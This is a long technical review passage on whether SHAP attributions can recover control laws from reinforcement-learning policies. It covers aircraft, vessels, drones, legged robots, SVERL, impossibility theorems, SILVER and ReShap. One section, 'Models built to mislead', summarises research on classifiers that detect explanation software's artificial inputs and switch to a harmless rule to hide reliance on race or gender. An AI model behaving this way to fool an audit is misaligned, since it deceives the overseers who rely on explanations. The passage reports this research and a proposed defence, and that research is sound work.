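The sums are the same in every row. Since the base value is also the same for every state, the explained output must have been identical at all six points. The angle of attack went from −8 to 20 degrees over those points, so SHAP was not explaining the listed angle. Raz and colleagues scaled the SHAP inputs to between 0 and 1, so the policy may have received numbers in the wrong units, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this. It is also unclear where the angle of −10 degrees came from, because 11 evenly spaced angles from −20 to 20 are 4 degrees apart and do not include it.

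The SHAP values in the table can't support the paper's conclusion that velocity caused the step from −8 to −10 degrees and altitude caused the later jumps. The overall ranking comes from the same analysis, so it also needs to be redone.

The robustness tests only partly support the ranking. In sets of 50 simulated missions, the policy always succeeded when the starting altitude varied by up to 5 per cent, the flight path angle by up to 10 per cent or the velocity by up to 20 per cent. Raz and colleagues connect the policy's sensitivity to altitude with altitude's large SHAP values. But starting higher also makes the task harder, because the vehicle has further to descend, so missions could fail even if the policy ignored altitude.

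A false altitude reading is a better test because it changes the policy's input without moving the vehicle. Readings of up to twice the true altitude during the first 20 seconds had no noticeable effect on the mission, but ten-second disturbances between 20 and 40 seconds caused a failure. The policy therefore appears to tolerate large altitude errors early in the descent but to need accurate readings late in it.

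Finally, they compared the policy with an optimal-control solution. The optimal descent took 27.1 seconds and the policy's took 35.5, about 31 per cent longer. The optimal solution held the angle of attack at −20 degrees for more than half the flight, then raised it to 20 degrees to level out. The policy descended less steeply at first. This comparison measures how good the policy is, and it would also be a good way to judge a recovered switching rule.

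### Ships, microgrids and drones

Two papers from 2025 use SHAP to identify the important inputs of controllers that learn while operating. *Explainable and Safety Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (Farzanegan and Jagannathan, 2025) presents a tracking controller tested on a simulated shipboard power system. The controller uses a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps the system's state inside a safe region. Its cumulative cost was over 35 per cent lower than that of an existing actor-critic controller.

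This controller's safety term comes from the standard conditions for constrained optimisation, under which a constraint has no effect while the system is within its limit and changes the command once the system reaches it. Any recovered law should therefore have different gains in the two cases, and a single line fitted to both would match neither. An analyst would also have to freeze the weights, as van Zijl did.

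In *Multi-Model Safe Neuro-Optimal Output Tracking Control of Autonomous Surface Vessels* (Farzanegan and Jagannathan, 2025), the same researchers combine a similar controller with a method that stops it forgetting what it learned when the vessel's dynamics change. This reduced the cumulative cost by 17 per cent and the root-mean-square error by 32 per cent. As with the power system, the improvement is evidence for the controller but doesn't show whether SHAP found the right inputs. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) obtained attributions for a docking vessel without SHAP, by approximating the network with a tree of linear formulas that runs beside it in real time.

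Nejati Amiri and Guéniat trained a PPO policy to manage a microgrid, a small local electricity network, hour by hour. Using SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around one decision), they found that the policy's decisions depend on the net energy balance, the recent battery charge and the demand from different loads.

In *Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions*, Andres, Martinez and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to compare policies from different training set-ups. The basic PPO policy has 15 inputs: three each for attitude, angular velocity, linear velocity, position and the displacement to the next waypoint. It outputs a velocity command for each of the three axes. Training with a tighter limit on the distance to each waypoint worked best, and the importance of the inputs differed between set-ups.

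Those differences need not mean that the gains differed, because importance also depends on how much each input varies. If SHAP uses each policy's own flights, the distance from the path will seem less important for a policy that strays less, even at the same gain. Using the same recorded states for every policy would remove this effect. Recovering physical gains would also require the true scaling of the commands. The paper gives each command as a fraction of the maximum velocity between 0 and 1, but that range would not let the drone fly backwards along an axis, which it must do to complete a circle.

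*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020), an older drone study, comes closer to recovering a control law. It analyses 2,858 time steps from 20 flights. Features that a neural network extracts from images dominated the commands for horizontal and vertical velocity, and no one could write a short formula in terms of those features. For the yaw command, however, SHAP values rose with the angle error and fell with the angular speed, which is the pattern of a proportional-plus-derivative law. The slopes of the SHAP values plotted against these two inputs would give the law's gains, which an open-loop test could then check.

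### Legged robots

The walker, hopper and ant of Engelhardt and colleagues still appear to be the main SHAP examples for legged robots, and these are simple simulated bodies. Research on more realistic machines has used other methods. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) examines policies that copy a reference motion, which they receive through two encoders, one based on wavelets and one without a fixed structure. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated robots in parallel and shuffled an encoder's output among them at every step. They tested all four combinations of intact and shuffled encoders, which an exact Shapley calculation with the two encoders as players would also require. The payoff here is how well the robot tracks the motion, not the value of a command.

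The humanoid relied mainly on the unstructured encoder and the quadruped on the wavelet encoder. The researchers then gave the wavelet encoder more detailed data. Tracking improved substantially for the quadruped and hardly changed for the humanoid, as expected from the attribution. Few of the SHAP studies include such a strong check of their attributions.

In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) studied walking policies through their Jacobian, the table of local gains from every input to every command. Its effective rank is roughly the number of independent ways in which the commands respond to the inputs. In networks with normalisation and residual connections, this rank was more than one higher when leg swing dominated than when stance did. A linear policy has the same Jacobian at every state, so the gains of these policies must change during a stride. A recovered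 law would need separate gains for at least the swing and stance phases.

### Studies that test an explicit policy

*ReShap* (2026) tests explicit replacements for a trained policy. It fits a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the policy's recorded states and actions, not to SHAP values. It then measures how often or how closely the replacement matches the policy (the open-loop test) and what return the replacement earns when it acts alone (the closed-loop test). SHAP only helps to explain the replacement, so a good score doesn't show that slopes read from SHAP plots would make a working controller.

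Of the studies here, only the Cessna studies built a control law from SHAP slopes and tested it. The table groups the SHAP studies by how far they got toward building and testing a law.

| Result | Study and task | Algorithm | Inputs | SHAP variant | Finding | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Farzanegan and Jagannathan, shipboard power | Online actor-critic | System state | SHAP explainer model | Important inputs identified | Cost comparison, which tests only the controller |
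| Ranking | Farzanegan and Jagannathan, surface vessel | Online actor-critic | Estimated vessel state | SHAP | Important inputs identified | Cost and error comparison, which tests only the controller |
| Ranking | Nejati Amiri and Guéniat, microgrid | PPO | Energy balance, battery charge, loads | SHAP | Decisions depend on all three | LIME as a second method |
| Ranking | Andres and colleagues, quadcopter in wind | PPO | 15 flight and waypoint values | SHAP | Importance varies with training | Simulated flights, which test only the controller |
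| Ranking | Raz and colleagues, emergency descent | PPO | Time, altitude, velocity, path angle | KernelSHAP | Altitude first, but the explained output is unclear | Robustness tests; optimal solution for the policy |
| Contributions over time | Yue and colleagues, flying wing | PPO | Flight, coupling and time-lagged states | KernelSHAP | Account of control and delay compensation | Flight dynamics |
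| Signs | Liessner and colleagues, car speed | DDPG | Speed, acceleration, five speed-limit values | DeepLIFT-based | High speed lowers the command, a high limit raises it | Expert knowledge |
| Shape | *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, drone | Deep reinforcement learning | Image features and flight states | SHAP | Yaw command rises with angle error, falls with angular speed | Inspection of plots |
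| Shape | Bezold and colleagues, air compressors | PPO | Pressure, forecasts, loads | Not named | Nearly linear in pressure and forecast | Input sweeps and gradients |
| Explicit law | van Zijl, Cessna in ordinary flight | IDHP | Four for the elevator, six for ailerons and rudder | DeepSHAP | Linear laws | Open loop, then closed loop on the same mission |
| Explicit law | de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, Cessna near stall and in sideslip | IDHP | Flight states and references | DeepSHAP | Nearly linear laws with changing gains | Open loop only: close for ailerons and rudder, poor for elevator |

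## What attribution on the actor cannot show

SHAP on the actor explains why a command has its value, but not what effect the command has on the machine, because the calculation does not include the machine's dynamics. If the same actor flew two different aircraft, the same recorded states would give the same SHAP values, even if only one of the aircraft were stable.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent that plans the shortest route through a city. At one junction, left and right are equally good. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign there and right if it doesn't. The sign should get a large share of the credit for the decision, but it doesn't affect how soon the agent arrives.

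### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), separates these questions. The 2025 version by Beechey and colleagues defines three games. The players in each game are the inputs, and only the payoff for a set $C$ of known inputs differs between them.

| Game | Payoff $v(C)$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | $\mathbb{E}[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$ | The mean command to expect when only the inputs in $C$ are known |
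| Outcome | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$ | The return when the policy knows only $C$ in the current state and every input elsewhere |
| Prediction | $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$ | The estimate of the return to expect when only the inputs in $C$ are known |

Here $s$ is the current state, $S$ is a state that the policy visits, $\mu$ is the mean command, $G_t$ is the return and $\hat V$ is an estimate of the return, such as a critic's. If the actions are discrete, the probability of an action replaces the mean command.

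The earlier road-sign example shows how the games differ. The self-driving car turns right at the first junction and left at the second. It receives −1 point for each turn and 10 points for reaching the destination, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would take the car to the destination by another route of the same length. If it turned right at the second, it would leave the map, for a return of −1.

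If the car knows neither the arrow nor the distance, it turns left or right with equal probability, so its expected return is 8 at the first junction and (9 − 1)/2 = 4 at the second. With conditional values, either input identifies the junction, so knowing one raises the expected return at the second junction to 9. Each input's outcome value there is ½[(9 − 4) + (9 − 9)] = 2.5. For predictions, the estimate starts at its average, 8.5, and knowing either input changes it to 8 or 9, depending on the junction.

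| Game | First junction: arrow, distance | Second junction: arrow, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the chosen turn) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At the first junction, the inputs affect which way the car turns but not the return, since both routes are equally long. The inputs' prediction values are negative because they show that the car is at the junction farther from the destination. If the car steers by the arrow alone and marginal values replace the conditional ones, the outcome values at the second junction become 5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance.

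The difference between outcomes and predictions is even clearer in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so the estimated return is zero in every position. All nine squares therefore have a prediction value of zero, even when the opponent is about to complete a line. The opponent's two marks in that line have the highest outcome values, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

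For a fast controller, hiding inputs in a single state is a poor way to measure their effect on performance. In the example aircraft from the closed-loop test, with $\dot q = -1.6q - 4u$, a command that is wrong by 0.5 degrees for one 0.02-second step changes the pitch rate by only 0.04 degrees per second, and the next command starts to correct it. The 2023 paper also defines a global game, which hides the inputs in every state. Engelhardt and colleagues did something close to this when they fixed one input at its average for whole episodes, and on the hopper the results had almost no relation to SHAP importance.

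Beechey and colleagues tested SVERL on grids, board games and similar tasks with discrete actions. Their 2025 paper defines the behaviour game for continuous actions but gives no worked example, and it leaves outcomes in continuous control to future work.

### Whether the earlier uses were wrong

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete". They mainly criticized applying SHAP to a value function and treating the result as an explanation of performance. Hiding an input from the value function never changes the policy, so the calculation leaves out the policy change that would affect the return. In one of their grids, the best move is north from every square, so knowing its coordinates cannot affect the agent's return. But in one square, the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5, because knowing it lowers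 the predicted return from 8.5 to 8.

Their criticism of applying SHAP to a policy is milder. They accept that the values describe each input's contribution to the decision, but show that ranking inputs this way can differ from ranking them by their contribution to performance. In one square of another grid, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best move, but the two contribute equally to the return because knowing the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst move more likely.

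Attribution on an actor with a continuous command is therefore "incomplete". The 2025 paper treats this use of SHAP, including the car study by Liessner and colleagues and the lever study by Remman and colleagues, as the behaviour game with the random variation in the command set to zero. Its remaining objection is that SHAP software uses marginal values, but the road-sign example showed that these are the better choice for reading a gain.

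Averaging action numbers is incorrect for some policies with discrete actions. If action 1 is "turn left", 2 is "brake" and 3 is "turn right", the average of a left turn and a right turn is "brake", which is meaningless. Applying SHAP to the probability of each action avoids this problem.

### A gain does not settle stability

The simplest machine that shows why has one state $x$, which should stay at zero:

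$$\dot x = a x + b u, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \dot x = (a - bk)\,x$$

The number $a$ describes how the machine moves without control, and $b$ describes how strongly the actuator affects it. A deviation shrinks only if $bk$ is greater than $a$. SHAP on the actor recovers the slope $-k$ but gives no information about $a$ or $b$. The four machines below have the same controller, with $k = 2$.

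| $a$ | $b$ | $a - bk$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Stable |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Unstable, because the feedback is too weak |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | Unstable, because the actuator pushes the wrong way |
| −1 | −0.25 | −0.5 | Stable, although the feedback slows the recovery |

An engineer who calls a slope "stabilising" may mean that the command opposes a deviation or that the whole loop returns to rest. The slope and the direction in which the actuator pushes are enough to establish the first claim, but the second also requires the sizes of $a$ and $b$.

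Van Zijl's elevator law has a gain of −0.408 on the pitch rate, which looks destabilising, and 0.746 on the tracking error. On the example aircraft, where $a = -1.6$ and $b = -4$, the pitch-rate term alone would indeed make the loop slightly unstable, with deviations doubling about every 22 seconds. With both terms and a fixed reference $q_{ref}$, the pitch rate follows

$$\dot q = 0.032\,q - 2.984\,(q - q_{ref})$$

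This loop is stable and settles within about 1 per cent of the reference. Without the "destabilising" term, it would settle faster but reach only 65 per cent of the reference. The label describes the term correctly, but an engineer who acted on it would remove a term the controller needs.

De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen interpret a positive pitch-rate gain near the stall as damping. The gain's sign supports this interpretation, but whether the damping is sufficient depends on how the aircraft responds in that condition.

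A gain that is too large can also make the loop unstable. If $a = 0$ and the command arrives after a delay of $\tau$ seconds, the loop is stable only if $bk$ is positive and less than $\pi/(2\tau)$. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the upper limit on $bk$ is about 15.7. The dependence plot looks equally straight above and below this limit, so its straightness does not show whether the loop is stable.

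With several states, stability depends on all the gains together. For a controller like van Zijl's, an engineer can check stability using the matrices $F$ and $G$ of the local model, which the controller estimates as it flies. Let $K$ contain the recovered gains on the states, with the gains on errors added to those on the matching states. In this local model, small deviations die out if every eigenvalue of $F + GK$ has a magnitude below 1. The check depends on how accurate the estimates of $F$ and $G$ are, and it leaves out the outer loop that supplies the reference.

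### Outside the data and behind the inputs

The marginal SHAP calculation combines inputs from different moments but never takes any single input beyond its recorded range, so it cannot show how the actor responds outside that range. For example, one actor might follow $u = 2e$ for every error $e$, while another follows the same law up to an error of 3 and $u = 12 - 2e$ above it. If the recorded errors lie between −1 and 1, the two actors have identical SHAP values. At an error of 7, the first commands 14 and the second commands −2, which pushes the machine the wrong way.

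More background data from the same flights cannot show whether the recovered law holds for errors larger than those flights contain. An engineer can run the actor on larger errors, but if training never included them, the resulting commands may depend mostly on the shape of the network's activation functions. It is safer to state the range in which the recovered law holds and use another controller outside it.

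A recurrent policy hides part of its law in its memory. Suppose a policy running at 50 steps a second stores the accumulated error $h$ and commands

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + 0.02\,e_t, \qquad u_t = 2e_t + 0.5h_t$$

The policy has both proportional and integral action, so if an error of 1 lasts for ten seconds, the command rises from about 2 to 7. With the stored value held fixed, the slope for the current error is 2.01, which looks like proportional control alone. Including $h_{t-1}$ among the inputs would show that it has a gain of 0.5 on the command. In a trained network, the memory usually consists of many numbers without physical units, so even a complete set of slopes may not translate into a recognisable control law. Recording the response to a constant error would be a more direct test.

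The recovered law doesn't reveal the training objective either. Suppose the objective is to minimise the integral of $Qx^2 + u^2$ for the one-state machine, where $Q$ is the penalty on the deviation. With $b = 1$, the best gain is

$$k = a + \sqrt{a^2 + Q}$$

A gain of 3 is optimal for $Q = 3$ if $a = 1$, and for $Q = 9$ if $a = 0$. Someone who saw only the actor could not tell which penalty the designer had used. Training may also have stopped before reaching the optimum, in which case the gain reflects the training run as well as the objective.

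A slope also does not identify a physical cause. A gain on the angle of attack means that the actor's command responds to the sensor reading, whether or not the reading is accurate. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms and that hypotheses based on them need separate tests. Van Zijl's explanation that the pitch-rate gain offsets the aircraft's natural damping is one such hypothesis. To test it, an engineer could halve the damping in the simulator, retrain the controller several times and see whether the gain falls by roughly half.

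### How near-linearity limits the errors

Several general objections to Shapley values rely on models that depart from a simple formula somewhere in the input space. For a nearly linear actor, it is possible to limit how much this matters. Suppose the actor differs from a linear law by at most $\varepsilon$ on all the recorded and artificial states that the calculation uses. By the linearity condition, the SHAP values are those of the linear law plus those of the remainder. Each step in the Shapley average for the remainder is a difference between two numbers of size at most $\varepsilon$, so for exact marginal values

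$$\big|\phi_i - w_i(x_i - \bar x_i)\big| \le 2\varepsilon$$

For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 degrees of elevator and the error ranges over 2 degrees per second, a slope taken from the two ends of the plot is wrong by at most 0.02. The straight lines must fit the actor on the artificial states as well as the recorded ones, because the artificial states also affect the SHAP values. With few inputs, exact enumeration already runs the actor on all of these artificial states, so checking $\varepsilon$ takes no further evaluations.

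Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice between conditional and marginal values as a "catch-22". Conditional values depend on which redundant inputs the analyst includes. For the earlier actor $u = -2e$, whose error has a correlation of 0.9 with the pitch rate $q$, the conditional value of the error was $-2e + 0.9q$. If the aircraft has a second pitch-rate sensor with identical readings, that value becomes $-2e + 1.2q$. The average slope of the error's plot changes from −1.19 to −0.92, further from the true gain of −2, although the actor uses neither sensor. Marginal values stay at $-2e$ for the error and zero for both sensors. Conditional values can therefore give the engineer the wrong gain even when the actor is nearly linear.

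One objection to marginal values, raised earlier, is that the model has to extrapolate to impossible states. The limit of $2\varepsilon$ still holds if the actor stays close to the linear law on those states.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the linearity condition, which they call additivity. For a product of independent inputs that all average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, even if one is ten times as large as another. This equal split makes a scheduled gain appear to change by only half as much as it does. They do agree that Shapley values are meaningful for a linear law.

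### Models built to mislead

A dishonest developer can exploit the extrapolation. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that based their decisions on race or gender alone when the input looked like real data. A second model detected the artificial inputs that explanation software creates and switched the classifier to a harmless rule for them. The researchers report that the explanations did not flag the sensitive attribute as important on data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants.

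Nothing in reinforcement learning favours this particular deception, and an actor that stays nearly linear on the artificial states cannot follow a second rule there. But an ordinary network could behave differently on impossible states by accident. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. For a controller, the open-loop test already offers good protection, because it compares the recovered law with commands at real states, and a law recovered from the harmless rule would not match them.

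### Impossibility results

A single SHAP value can be a poor guide to what happens when its input changes. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. The output is at its maximum at $x = 1$, so increasing $x$ would lower it, although the SHAP value of 2 there might suggest the opposite.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It covers SHAP and every other method whose shares add up to the output relative to the baseline and which treats the terms of an additive model separately. If the model can be any moderately flexible neural network, then for any SHAP value and any behaviour near the current state, some network has both. A test based only on the SHAP value therefore cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether the output rises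 or falls with the input.

Two actors show how this works. Let the background contain the errors −1 and 1.

| Actor | Command at $e = 0.5$ | Base value | SHAP value | Gain at $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u = 2e$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $u = 2 - 2\lvert e\rvert$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The two actors have the same SHAP value at one state, but their gains have opposite signs. A second state, $e = 0.25$, distinguishes them because their SHAP values there are 0.5 and 1.5. Recovering a law from many states is therefore a different task from the one in the theorem, which uses the attribution at a single state.

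The dependence plot does not remove the problem for every actor, because a strongly scheduled controller can have a clean SHAP slope with the wrong sign. For example, suppose $u = q\,e$, where $q$ is the pitch rate and $e$ is the error. If the average pitch rate is −3 and the current pitch rate is 1, the SHAP slope for the error is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, although the true gain is +1. As before, this assumes that the error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the pitch rate.

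Bilodeau and colleagues also looked for the problem in trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The paper states that the theorem does not apply to linear models or to questions about infinitesimally small changes, for which the gradient is correct.

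Their general remedy is to define the question precisely and run the model repeatedly. Suppose the output is zero at some point and changes by at most 1 unit per unit of input, and the question is whether it reaches 0.01 anywhere within 0.05 of that point. For one input, their formula gives a 92 per cent chance of detecting such a change with five random evaluations. For ten inputs varied together, they estimate that a chance of over 90 per cent requires roughly 20,000 evaluations, which is only about a million multiplications for an actor as small as van Zijl's.

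*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that inputs that cannot affect a decision can have non-zero Shapley values, while relevant inputs can have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can rank above relevant ones in functions with yes-or-no inputs. An irrelevant input can also get a non-zero value at an actuator limit. Suppose the command is $e + q$, limited to between −2 and 2, where $q$ is the pitch rate and stays between −1 and 1. At $e = 5$ and $q = 1$, the pitch rate has no influence on the command, but its SHAP value is 0.5 with a background of zero. For a linear actor, a relevant input with a SHAP value of zero is harmless, because this happens whenever the input equals its average, and the slope of SHAP value against input still gives the gain.

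### Correlated inputs and plausible stories

Even for a perfectly linear actor with two inputs, SHAP values may not show which input matters more for the task. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The proof requires only that equally good models can use the inputs differently. For example, if the reference hardly moves from zero, the tracking error and the pitch rate are nearly equal, so the laws $u = 2e$, $u = 2q$ and $u = e + q$ produce almost the same flight. Exact marginal SHAP values give the right gains for each frozen actor, but a second training run may produce a different actor and reverse the ranking. An engineer should therefore retrain from several random starting points before calling one input more important for the task, and should vary the reference so that the laws no longer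 behave alike.

People can also misread correct SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study they cite, managers accepted a model partly because its most important inputs matched their intuition.

Even specialists can explain wrong numbers convincingly. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why a simulated taxi's vertical coordinate contributed more to its performance than its horizontal one. In their 2025 paper, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions and that their explanation had considered only some of the combinations in the Shapley average. Writing down the expected sign and approximate size of each gain before looking at the plots would make such a mistake easier to notice.

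## When another method recovers the law better

If an actor is linear, ordinary regression of its commands on its inputs gives all the gains at once, and SHAP adds nothing. An actor with $M$ inputs has $M$ gains and one constant, so $M + 1$ sufficiently different states are enough to solve for them. With four inputs, that takes five runs of the actor, whereas exact SHAP values with 200 background states take 3,200 runs for a single state. SHAP is more useful when the actor is nonlinear, but even then other methods often reach a formula sooner.

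### Three readings of one small policy

Take the actor

$$u = \tanh(2e + 0.5q)$$

where $e$ is the measured pitch rate minus the reference and $q$ is the pitch rate. We use the same 21 states as in the earlier saturation example: seven errors from −1.5 to 1.5, each combined with a pitch rate of −1, 0 and 1.

The actor's derivative with respect to an input is its local gain at one operating point. An engineer can estimate it by running the actor with that input slightly raised and then slightly lowered, which takes two evaluations per input. A backward pass, which training already uses, gives the derivatives for all the inputs at once.

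| Method | Actor evaluations | Gain on $e$ | Gain on $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at $e = 0$, $q = 0$ | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Derivative at $e = 1$, $q = 0$ | 4 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Regression of $u$ on the inputs | 21 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Regression of $\operatorname{artanh} u$ on the inputs | 21 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Straight line through the SHAP values | 1,764 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Slope of the SHAP values at $e = 0$, $q = 0$ | 336 | 1.86 | 0.32 |

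Both gains fall by 93 per cent at an error of 1. Derivatives at several points show this fall, but the derivative at zero, though exact, does not. Plain regression explains 91 per cent of the variance in the commands, yet its law corrects small errors at only 40 per cent of the right strength.

The straight line through the SHAP values has the same slopes as the regression. The two slopes agree for any actor when the inputs vary independently and the background data are also the states to explain, because the interactions that the Shapley formula divides up are uncorrelated with each single input. An engineer who only fits straight lines to the dependence plots therefore gets the same slopes as the regression but uses 84 times as many evaluations.

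Undoing the tanh before the regression recovers the law exactly, but, as with SHAP, this works only if the tanh is the actor's last step.

SHAP is more useful for explaining the size of a command. At $e = 1$ and $q = 0$ the command is 0.964, close to the limit. The SHAP values are 0.958 for the error and 0.006 for the pitch rate, so the error accounts for nearly all of the command. The derivative there is small, and a reader who looked only at it might conclude that the error hardly matters.

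Regression on flight recordings also can't separate the gains on $e$ and $q$ if the reference stays at zero, because $e$ and $q$ are then equal and any two gains that add up to 2.5 fit equally well. Derivatives and marginal SHAP values can separate the gains because computing them also runs the actor on states where $e$ and $q$ differ. Regression can do the same if the engineer adds such states to the data.

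Derivatives have a further advantage when the controller keeps learning. Each derivative needs only one state and the weights at that moment, so the analysis isn't limited to segments with nearly constant weights. One backward pass for each of the 13,500 steps in van Zijl's mission would give a continuous record of the gains, including the periods of fast learning that the segments left out.

The difference in computing time between SHAP and gradients grows with the number of inputs. Beechey and Şimşek describe the amount of computation as an obstacle to using Shapley values in reinforcement learning, whereas a backward pass takes about as long as a few runs of the actor, even with dozens of inputs.

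### SILVER: from Shapley values to a switching rule

When a controller chooses between a few fixed actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, its law is a boundary between regions of the state space. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, construct this boundary from Shapley values. Their method, now known as SILVER, has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record the states it visits.
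2. Calculate the conditional Shapley values at each state and collect them in a vector.
3. Group the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. Find vectors that are about equally far from two cluster centres, and look up the states they came from.
5. Fit a linear formula to these boundary states. Its sign determines the action.

They tested it on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. For each task they trained policies with three algorithms: PPO, DQN (which learns a value for each action) and A2C (an actor-critic method). The boundary for the DQN policy on CartPole is

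$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot x - 1.09\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018$$

where $x$ is the position of the cart and $\theta$ is the angle of the pole. The cart goes left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise. Only the ratios of the coefficients matter, because doubling all of them leaves every action unchanged. A cart to the right of centre tends to go further right, which looks like a mistake but tips the pole to the left, so that the cart can then follow it back.

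All three CartPole formulas reached the maximum score of 500 over ten episodes. On MountainCar, Li and colleagues report that the formulas for PPO and A2C scored better than the original policies, while the one for DQN scored slightly worse. The formulas' scores also varied less than those of the original policies.

Some of the printed MountainCar formulas do not fit these scores. For PPO, the boundary is $f = 0.35x - \dot x - 0.3$. In the standard task, position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity from −0.07 to 0.07, so $f$ is always negative and the car always accelerates to the right. The same is true of the A2C formula. A car that only accelerates to the right never gets out of the valley, so either the experiment used differently scaled inputs or the printed coefficients are wrong.

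It is also unclear what the Shapley values contribute. For a deterministic policy with two numbered actions, they add up to the chosen action minus the average action. The proof that a boundary exists relies on this sum, but the sum only restates which action the policy took, which can be read directly from the policy.

SILVER works only with discrete actions. Li and colleagues plan to handle continuous commands by dividing them into steps. Suppose van Zijl's elevator range were divided into 35 steps of about one degree. The published algorithm would then have to separate 595 pairs of actions, instead of producing a formula with four gains.

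### The extension to more actions

With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so distance no longer shows which action the state belongs to. Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, solve this by running the original policy on each boundary state and recording the action it chooses. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression, which gives each action a probability.

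They tested the extension on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with 9 actions and Road Runner with 18. A neural network first reduced the screen images to 16 features. The recordings cover 1,000 episodes, but the algorithm finds only one boundary state per pair of actions. That gives 153 states for Road Runner and 36 for Ms. Pac-Man, and 36 examples are very few for a formula with 16 inputs.

Decision trees usually scored best and linear regression worst. The tree for the PPO policy on Ms. Pac-Man slightly outscored the policy itself. Agreement with the policy didn't reliably predict the score. A logistic regression that chose the same action in 82.9 per cent of states scored badly, while a tree that agreed in only 54.7 per cent of states beat the original policy on Road Runner. Such a tree may play well, but it doesn't recover the policy's control law, because it often chooses different actions.

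### ReShap fits the policy directly

*ReShap*, by Qian, Guo and Zhao, drops the search for boundary states and fits a tree or a regression to the policy's actions at every state visited in 1,000 episodes. It doesn't use SHAP values to select the states or fit the model, so the replacement policy would be the same without them.

The table gives each replacement's return as a percentage of the original policy's return. It omits the A2C policies for the two Atari games because each always took the same action.

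| Task | Original | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

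Linear regression fails here because it predicts the action's index and rounds it. That failure isn't evidence against using linear regression for an elevator command, which is a number of degrees.

On the lunar lander, the tree agreed with the DQN policy in 78 per cent of states and the logistic regression agreed with it in 73 per cent, but the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. *ReShap* treats return as the main measure for this reason. But a replacement that recovers the policy's law should earn about the same return as the policy, so earning twice as much is as suspect as earning half.

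The paper prints readable trees cut to three levels, but these scores come from the complete trees. The inputs to the Atari trees also have no physical meaning, since they come from a neural network.

In *ReShap*'s comparison with SILVER on CartPole, the two methods performed about equally well over 100 episodes, so ordinary regression on all the states was enough for this task. The SILVER formulas in *ReShap* are identical to those in the original SILVER paper, so the two methods' formulas probably describe different trained policies. The coefficients therefore can't show which method stays closer to its policy.

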